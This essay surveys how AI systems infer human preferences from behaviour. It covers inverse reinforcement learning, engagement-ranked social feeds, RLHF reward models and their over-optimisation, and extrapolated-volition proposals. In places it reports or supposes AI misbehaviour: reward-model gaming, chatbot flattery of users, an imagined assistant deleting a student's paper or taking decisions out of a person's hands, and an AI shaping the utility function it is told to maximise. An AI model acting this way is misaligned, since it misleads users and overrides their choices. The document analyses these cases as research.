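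A bias can make a person's reward function easier to infer, if she really has the bias the observer assumes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with one reward in each direction beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so an observer can't infer her preference from her choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can tell which one she prefers.

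A more general approach is to assume that people do as well as they can with limited minds. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues use the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris and 30 per cent London, but adding a London trip without coffee raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40 per cent. The standard noise formula can't explain this, because it implies that an extra option can only reduce the shares of the others. De Peuter and colleagues assume instead that people have stable preferences but only a rough impression of each option's value. People therefore also compare options feature by feature, and the inferior London trip makes the other one look better.

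De Peuter and colleagues tested their model on people's choices of hotels, cars, rental properties and maps of voting districts. It predicted all four sets of choices better than the standard formula, although a rival model predicted the car choices best. Better prediction is some evidence for the model's account of how people choose, but a planner that just reproduced those choices would have predicted them too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea of a limited mind to attention and tries to infer people's biases from how they plan.

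Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but an assistant that wrongly attributed her behaviour to a bias towards immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

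Even if the error model is correct, there is still the question of who should decide. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is less than fully rational, an assistant that maximises her reward function gains by taking decisions out of her hands. An assistant that accepts the temptation theory of Nora has a reason to throw away her cake, and if the theory is wrong, it will have thrown away something she wanted.

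### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network as a planner, which took a description of the world and a reward function and produced a policy. Once the network had learned how a person plans, they could search for the reward function that made it reproduce her behaviour. They tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid with good and bad squares. Some gave in to nearby rewards, some were overconfident or too cautious, and others could not see far ahead.

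This approach also needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who always seeks low rewards is also consistent across tasks, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they knew the person's reward function for some tasks and used those tasks to learn her planner. In the other, they assumed that she was close to optimal and kept the learned planner close to a rational one.

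A learned planner could lead to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the person's bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy harmed the inferences far more than learning the biases improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would need to compromise between learning biases and building in the ones psychologists know about.

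The more informative assumption is that we know the rewards for some tasks. If we knew that Nora wanted to eat healthily at lunch, we could learn from her lunches how she gives in to temptation, and then interpret her behaviour in the evening. But somebody would still have to establish what she wants at lunch, and temptation might work differently in the evening.

### Assumptions people use on each other

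People interpret each other's behaviour every day, and often agree. Almost everyone would conclude that a man who goes red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out their plans. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

Armstrong has proposed giving machines these assumptions by treating people's judgments about someone's preferences and mistakes as evidence of what those are. If Nora's friends, and Nora herself on most mornings, all describe the evening cake as a lapse, the assistant should favour the temptation theory. This is probably the most natural of the replies, since the experiment with Alice and Beth relied on similar judgments. But such judgments differ between cultures and can even vary with the order of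 the questions, and people are often blind to their own biases. The assistant would also inherit people's prejudices about how others ought to live.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision, as Muehlhauser and Helm hoped to do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with an excellent hand, who will lose only if her opponent holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, even though her reward function in one is the negative of her reward function in the other.

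If we could read her thoughts as a computer program, we could see whether she was estimating from the cards or from his behaviour, and so learn what she wanted. The behavioural algorithm contains information that the policy leaves out. But we can read the program only if we know what its variables stand for, and nobody has labelled those in a human brain.

### Learners and people with different information

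Recent work mostly accepts that some assumption is necessary, and studies how much an observer can learn under a particular one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the person is only slightly wrong, so that a reward function close to her real one would explain her behaviour. If the observer misjudges how random her choices are, the learned function is her real one multiplied by a constant, which leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. If she is mistaken about her objective, the learned function includes her error, which further demonstrations cannot remove. The function then does about as well in new settings as she would, with little hope of outperforming her.

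People's choices also change as they learn what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best, so her early choices are a poor guide to her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about such a person.

The weaker assumption is that her average regret per choice eventually falls to zero. An observer can then find her best option by a crude method, predicting at each step that her reward function gives value only to her previous choice. But no method is guaranteed to find out *how much* she prefers thrillers to comedies, because she would settle on thrillers whether comedies were nearly as good or unbearable.

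The stronger assumption is that she settles into noisy rationality, with a known β. The observer can then recover the strength of her preferences from how often she picks each option. If β is 1 and she ends up watching thrillers 88 per cent of the time and comedies 12 per cent, thrillers are worth ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 more to her than comedies. Both assumptions require that she eventually learns what is good for her, which excludes people like the smoker, who make the same mistake every day.

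Some decisions look like mistakes only because the data are incomplete. A doctor may change a treatment because the patient looks worse, for example, but nobody records this. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation, and it would be unwise to infer that the doctor has strange goals. This approach assumes that experts do nearly the best they can with what they know, so it can mistake a bad decision for a good one based on unrecorded information.

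The reverse problem is to infer someone's beliefs when we already know their goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) covers this problem for AI systems. Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that the system chooses optimally given its beliefs and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was trained.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which succeed in 40 and 60 per cent of ordinary patients. Observers want to know what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. The AI would again choose the second treatment if it believed the success rates for those patients were 20 and 80 per cent, but would switch to the first if it believed they were 80 and 40 per cent. Both sets of beliefs fit everything anyone has observed. If a person switched treatments in the same way, an observer might wrongly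 conclude that her goals had changed.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for people who misperceive their own experiences. Suppose a woman chooses between two restaurants that serve her a good meal on 80 and 40 per cent of visits, but she notices only half of the good meals. She will behave exactly like someone who notices every good meal at restaurants that serve them on 40 and 20 per cent of visits. No method that uses only her choices can do better than guessing which case is hers, so an assistant can't tell whether she needs better restaurants or help noticing the good meals she already gets.

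Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can intervene may do better. Suppose a user is very confident in her favourite option, and the observer makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will switch to another option, but a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, will keep choosing it. The proof assumes that both users learn by a particular method, and that the bias grows with the user's confidence. The test would not detect the woman who misses half of her good meals, because she notices the bad ones as well as anyone does. To run it on real people, an observer would have to give them bad meals or bad recommendations on purpose.

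## Feeds and chatbots trained on a model of what people choose

Nora's assistant is imaginary, but companies already run systems that learn from people's choices. A social media feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to react to them, and developers train chatbots to give the kind of answer human raters pick. In both cases, engineers fit a descriptive utility function and then optimise it as if it were normative. Behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, so every such system needs an assumption about which ones are. The usual assumption for feeds is that people want more of whatever they spend time on.

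### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that makes this assumption to a party host. A guest eats a whole bowl of crisps almost without noticing, and the host refills it to be kind. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would put the bowl somewhere else. The paper deliberately leaves out profit, though critics often blame bad feeds on advertising. A platform designed only to make its users happy still goes wrong, because it can observe how long they stay but not how much good this does them.

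In their model, a user reads one post after another and has two selves. Her reflective self gets an average value of v from each post until she has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that she still wants more. Her impulsive self reacts faster. After each post there is a probability p that it takes her straight to the next one, before her reflective self can decide to leave. Each post also costs her 1, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The averages for a visit are then

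posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term comes from posts she wants to read, and the second from posts she reads after she has had enough. Each of those later posts brings her nothing and subtracts 1 from her total benefit. Her reflective self foresees this, so she doesn't open the app if she expects the total to be negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

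Suppose v is 1.5, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She reads 5 posts and gains 0.5 from each, for a total benefit of 2.5. The table shows what happens if the platform changes its posts.

| Posts on the platform | q | p | Posts read per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

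Visits grow from 5 posts to 7 whether the posts become more interesting or more moreish, so the platform can't tell from the length of visits which change it has made. If it keeps making posts more moreish, visits get longer until p reaches about 0.71. Beyond that, the user suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

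Moreish posts can also be better. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, the benefit peaks at 3.5 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is about 0.86 and visits last 11 posts. A platform that banned all moreish posts would therefore make this user worse off, but by less than one that maximised her time.

Engagement can mislead even if the user has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to mend a tap may watch a long series of videos when one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. To find out whether these conditions hold, the platform needs other evidence, such as surveys. If satisfaction first rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. But the platform shouldn't simply minimise the time users regret, because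 it could do that by having no visitors.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly take the reflective self's preferences to be the person's actual ones. Muehlhauser and Helm made the same kind of choice about the brain's model-based system, and the two choices have similar weaknesses. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives no value to anything the user reads after her reflective self has had enough, so it counts a joke she is glad to have come across at that point as wasted time.

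### The audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether a real feed showed people what they said they wanted. In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicted user reactions, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed.

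Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The study collected 1,730 sets of answers, some of them from people who took part more than once.

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation here measures how much people's average answers about the latest tweets varied.) But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18. The ranking favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47, and hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. It also left people feeling worse about their opponents. In a preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) also report that 62 per cent of the ranked political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 per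 cent of the latest ones.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. This behaviour suggests that users prefer the ranked feed, but their answers about political tweets suggest the opposite. The audit can't show which is right. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than surveys, partly because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear.

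The audit also may not have measured the effect of predicted engagement alone. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times among the latest tweets, a far bigger increase than for any other account. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had changed its code to spread his tweets more widely, which Musk denied.

### A feed based on what people say

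Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a different feed. Each person had judged about 20 tweets, and the new feed showed the 10 they most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. These tweets were happier than the ones Twitter had chosen, and less angry, sad and anxious. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Many people seem not to mind political insults aimed at their opponents.

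When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers did this because they judged less hostility to be better, not because participants had asked for it.

These results come from re-ranking only 20 tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected. A platform with millions to choose from might find polite tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in general.

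Platforms already make some use of surveys. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using people's answers about individual posts can help retain users. But platforms collect far fewer answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates the rankings.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that a feed can work against its users' values. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and protecting nature, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated on average at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those that X's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second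 study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things that match their values, but they also reply to things they object to. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of participants' reactions, yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If the ranking treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the person more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on reactions came from only 149 people. But if they are right, the weight on replies is a normative assumption, even if the engineers who set it considered it a technical detail.

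A feed may also change the people it learns from. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Researchers used a browser extension to vary the amount of hostile and anti-democratic content the volunteers saw on X, and the volunteers' political polarisation rose or fell with that amount. Earlier research on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect, so the question remains open. If the new result holds, X fits its ranking to choices that the ranking has already influenced.

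### A score fitted to raters' choices

Developers of chatbots can ask people directly which of two answers they prefer, so they don't have to guess from how long someone stays. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, which gives every answer a score r, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

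P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the formula for noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

Developers fit the scores by minimizing the total penalty across all choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 when the rater picks A and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 when the rater picks B. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score is ln(73/27) ≈ 1 higher than B's. Adding 10 to both scores would make no difference, because only the gap between them affects the prediction.

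The score therefore predicts raters' choices. It measures how reliably they pick one answer over another, which can be very different from how much better the answer is. Suppose that 99 of 100 raters prefer an answer with correct spelling to one full of mistakes, but only 60 prefer an answer with the right dose of a medicine to one with the wrong dose, because most raters can't tell which is right. The gap in score is ln(99/1) ≈ 4.6 for spelling and ln(60/40) ≈ 0.4 for the dose. Training would reward the chatbot more than ten times as much for correct spelling as for the correct dose.

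The score also doesn't distinguish doubt from disagreement. Suppose 60 raters always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer long ones. The gap is again 0.4, the same as if all 100 raters slightly favoured short answers. A chatbot trained on this score would write short answers for everyone, although 40 per cent of people firmly want long ones.

Like a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments, a reward model can average out the effects of raters' tiredness, but it keeps the errors they share. Goldberg's formulas only rated existing patients, while developers also use a reward model to train a chatbot to produce new answers that score higher.

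### When the score rises and quality falls

Suppose the true quality of an explanation with x examples is 4x − x². Raters judge explanations with zero, one or two examples, whose quality is 0, 3 and 4. A simple reward model fits a straight line to these judgements, which adds 2 points for every example. True quality falls back to 0 with four examples and to −12 with six, but the reward model's score keeps rising, so the chatbot learns to add examples long after they have stopped helping. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

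In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise posts from the internet, using a reward model to score its summaries. At first, people liked the summaries more as the score rose. When the researchers pushed the score much higher, people liked the summaries less, and eventually tended to prefer the ones that the reward model scored lower.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect more precisely. Asking people at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, and then selected answers that scored highly on the smaller models. When they did this by generating many answers and keeping the best one, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

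score on the large model = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would originally have written, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller model. The curve rises until d = a/(2b) and then falls. Training the smaller model on more data, or making it larger, let the answers improve further before they got worse. But the large model that stood in for the truth also only predicted people's choices, so the experiment could not detect errors that people themselves make.

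One of these errors is preferring flattery. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken view over a correct answer. A model that predicted those choices perfectly would also reward flattery. More data of the same kind can make the score predict raters' choices more accurately, but that doesn't help when raters pick the wrong answer.

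This became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly. Training the next model on those ratings would make the flattery worse.

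### Training the raters to fit the formula

Other errors arise because developers misunderstand how raters choose. This matters most when raters compare long sequences of actions, because developers have to assume what raters add up to judge each sequence. Most researchers assume that people prefer the sequence with the higher *partial return*, which is the total reward collected along it. People may instead prefer the sequence with less *regret*, meaning that its decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones.

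Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a simple game to compare these assumptions. A delivery vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 when it reaches its destination, which ends the game. Suppose it starts 5 moves from the destination, and raters compare two paths of 3 moves each:

- Path A picks up 2 coins but ends 6 moves from the destination. It has collected −3 + 2 = −1 point, and can finish the game with 43.
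- Path B goes straight towards the destination and ends 2 moves away. It has collected −3 points, and can finish the game with 45.

A is ahead by 2 points on partial return, so the partial-return version of the formula predicts that 88 per cent of raters will pick it. But if 45 is the best possible total, A has 2 points of regret and B has none, so the regret version predicts that only 12 per cent will pick A. If raters pick B, a machine that assumes partial return will infer that they dislike coins.

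Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues responded to such a mistake by trying to change the raters' answers, whereas researchers would normally change the formula. They first taught the raters how the game's scoring worked, so that they could check whether a machine learned the right reward function from the answers.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Each kind of information moved people's choices significantly towards the matching formula. But developers could not use this method in practice, because they would already need to know the reward function.

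They then trained groups of 10 people to calculate either partial return or regret and choose by it. Both groups followed their rule much more closely than untrained people did. Compared with untrained people, the machine learned a good reward function more often from those trained on regret but less often from those trained on partial return. The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that all the training helped the machine to learn. In another test, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game. Training in partial return still affected their choices, but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out.

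Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved a group of 9 people slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move another group of 9 towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the question about decision-making again had no significant effect. A new question, meant to favour a third formula, did not move people significantly towards it but did towards regret.

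Trained raters' answers may describe the formula they were taught rather than the raters themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their underlying reward functions, not the functions themselves. This is plausible in the delivery game, where the researchers supplied the scoring and could compare it with what the machine learned. Telling people exactly what a question means is also reasonable, because someone might say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying a ticket is unwise. Partial return explains the first answer and regret explains the second, so a researcher needs to know which question the person was answering.

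The training is harder to defend when raters judge a chatbot and nobody knows the right scores. If their answers fit the formula more closely after training, it could be because training helped them express their values, or because they put their values aside and applied the rule. There is some reason for concern, because in the second game untrained people followed the regret formula more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return formula. That training seems to have taught a way of choosing that does not come naturally. Developers could check by asking the same people some weeks later, without mentioning the rule, whether they approve of how the finished system behaves.

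Even untrained raters may do more than report what they like. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a machine sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should follow.

### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should ask about norms in the first place. They criticise what they call *preferentist* assumptions, which hold that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents maximise expected utility. On this view, an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences.

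One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that preferences derive from a person's reasons and values, such as honesty or kindness, and a score records only the resulting choice. People's preferences also change over time and across settings, so an assistant that aims to satisfy them must decide which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put everything they care about on a single scale.

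For everything else, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards that suit a system's role. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether her essay is ready to hand in. It isn't, but she would enjoy hearing that it is, and would give that answer a thumbs-up. Training the chatbot on her ratings would therefore reward flattery. If its developers hold it to the standard of a good tutor, it should tell her what is wrong with the essay, however she rates the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each system's standards to be negotiated by the people it affects, who for a tutor might include students, teachers and parents. They expect such negotiations to produce many systems with different standards, instead of one system that follows the combined preferences of humanity.

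Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one that showed the latest posts first, and one that its designers based on their own view of healthy discussion. The third feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. They found that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. But somebody had to decide what counts as toxic, and people who disagree about politics may also disagree about that.

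Defenders of preference learning can reply that the student's example shows only that the developers measured the wrong preference. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of inverse reinforcement learning, uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, and argues that machines should remain uncertain about what people prefer. On this definition, if the student wants a tutor who tells her the truth, that is a preference too. She might well say so if the developers asked her before the term began, instead of just after she had read a disappointing answer. This is a good reply, but the developers still have to decide that her answer before the term should count for more than her thumbs-up, and they can't learn that from either response.

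A second reply is that standards also have to come from people's judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, since they want people to negotiate them, but they would ask people a different question. Someone asked what a good tutor would do can set aside how much she enjoys praise, which she may not do if asked which answer she prefers. However, people can disagree about standards as much as about preferences, and a negotiation can favour whoever has the most power.

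Standards also don't remove the need for something like a reward model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI. They had a language model compare answers according to written principles, fitted a preference model to those comparisons, and trained a chatbot to score highly on it. The score predicts which answer the language model will judge closer to the principles, and a chatbot can over-optimise that prediction too. Using human judges would not avoid the problem, because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, raters often interpret principles such as helpfulness and honesty differently. A standard of honest tutoring will therefore prevent flattery only if whoever applies it can recognise flattery in a well-written answer.

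## Extrapolating the person instead of the function

A reward model fitted to a student's ratings of her tutor leaves out any thinking that might lead her to revise them. Some proposals for powerful AI systems therefore begin with a model of the whole person. The system works out what that person would conclude under better conditions, and a utility function comes in only at the end.

### What Fred wants

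The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which introduces the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his *volition*, which is to have box B. We hardly notice that we are extrapolating when we say that Fred really wants box B, because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so much like the actual one.

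Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, so it is harder to say what code he would want a powerful AI to have. He would need years of education to answer, and he might end up with any of several views. Some of his present wishes still apply. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

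To find Fred's volition, an AI would take a reading of his brain, or an approximate model of his mind, and combine it with what the AI knows about the world. It would then work out what Fred would want if four things were different:

- He knew more. This is enough to move him from box A to box B.
- He thought faster, which includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
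- He were more the person he wished he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. The AI finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less of it, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include the killing.
- He had grown up further together with other people. The AI simulates people influencing each other, because nobody works out their values alone in a padded cell.

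The procedure should count only the desires that Fred would want it to count, and it can rewrite itself if people would want it to.

The middle step, from Fred's brain to Fred's volition, is missing. Yudkowsky calls it "something complicated" and warns that naming a procedure after its purpose does not make it work, since someone could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the movement of his leaves.

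Even so, the proposal has a better starting point than Muehlhauser and Helm's plan to extract a utility function first and then correct it. Fred's brain contains his responses to lessons and arguments as well as his current preferences. Ann and Ben are therefore different inputs from the beginning, despite their identical donation records. Yudkowsky also doubted that there was a function to extract. He wrote that human psychology does not run on utility functions, so merely choosing to describe it with one introduces some error. In the summary in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI first finds the desires on which people would converge. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* similarly describes extending a person's current decision-making process.

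Aron Vallinder's thesis outline *Preferences* takes the staged approach of determining people's preferences, extrapolating them to full information and then combining them. He therefore had to ask in what sense the informed preferences were still the ones people had started with. Yudkowsky extrapolates the person instead, so he can let Fred's preferences change completely, as long as Fred is the one who changes them. But this only helps if we can recognise the person at the end as Fred.

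### When wishes cohere

Yudkowsky proposed to extrapolate everyone alive, and to act only where their volitions agreed. He described three ways in which a volition can be unfit to act on:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. There may be a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. If Fred gets the banana he won't want it, and if he doesn't get it he will complain.
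- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance volition at once, and a medium-distance one after a long education. A long-distance volition would make no sense to him at all.

Coherence is strong agreement between volitions that have little spread or muddle. It differs from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people can outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

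AI Alignment Forum's *Value Extrapolation* lists the convergence of different people's values among the possible benefits of extrapolation, but Yudkowsky also planned for the case where they don't converge. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI is supposed to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about degrees of agreement might not belong in the initial procedure, because people who must compromise on everything can hardly remove the rule that makes them compromise. The initial procedure only had to be good enough to find out what procedure people would want instead.

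He also did not settle who should check the result. One option was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage, and a judge who applies today's values could likewise block an improvement. Without a judge, people would have to trust a machine whose conclusions nobody had seen.

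Yudkowsky wanted much stricter limits in ordinary life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. He thought a machine called for different precautions. This depends heavily on the machine being better than Fred's friends at predicting what Fred would come to think.

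### A function defined by someone's deliberation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define an idea of this kind exactly. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly.

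Christiano's definition is a thought experiment. It starts with a mathematical model of a particular person, which could be identified, for example, from detailed recordings of her brain, without anyone needing to understand how the brain works. The modelled person is then placed in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as she likes. She can study, run experiments, consult copies of herself and build institutions to keep her reasoning on course. When she has finished, she writes down a utility function U. The programmers tell the AI to maximise U, whatever it turns out to be.

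The AI does not have to run this deliberation, which could take more computing power than exists. The trillionth digit of a number can have a definite value that nobody has calculated, and we can still have reasonable opinions about it. In the same way, the AI can estimate what the person would write. Suppose it is considering a project and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she would give the result a utility of 1, and a 10 per cent chance that she would give it −20. If doing nothing has a utility of 0, then

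expected utility of the project = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

and the AI should leave the project alone, although she would probably have approved.

This also avoids the two-stage plan, because the definition doesn't start with a function that describes the person. Its only utility function is the one she writes at the end, which is meant to be normative from the outset. This is close to what the objector in the 2012 thread had asked for.

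Christiano also leaves more to the modelled person than Yudkowsky does. That person decides which facts to learn, whether to become more like the person she wishes she were, and when to stop. A commenter under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes the design because it is more agnostic about metaethics than a later rival, but worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, including the status games they are playing, and that many people may want to freeze their views against further reflection. Someone who wanted that could write down her present opinions soon after entering the simulation.

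The modelled person might also try to predict how the AI will use her answer, perhaps by running a copy of it. The AI's behaviour could then influence what she writes, so the AI would have a reason to behave in whatever way led her to write an easily maximised function. She could avoid this by refusing to think about the AI in much detail, but the definition would then depend on her noticing the danger.

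Christiano claimed only that the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers asked what people would want under better conditions long before anyone connected the question with machines. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. Someone else has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, but would love it if he did. If what is good for people depends on their desires, it seems to depend on the desires they would have if better informed. Sobel traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced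 both.

In 1979, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to want it when we imagined it as fully as possible. Peter Railton treated the informed person as an adviser, so that what is good for Fred is what a fully informed Fred, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual Fred to want. The informed Fred may want different things for himself, because his situation is different. He has no use for a map, for example, but he would want the actual Fred to have one.

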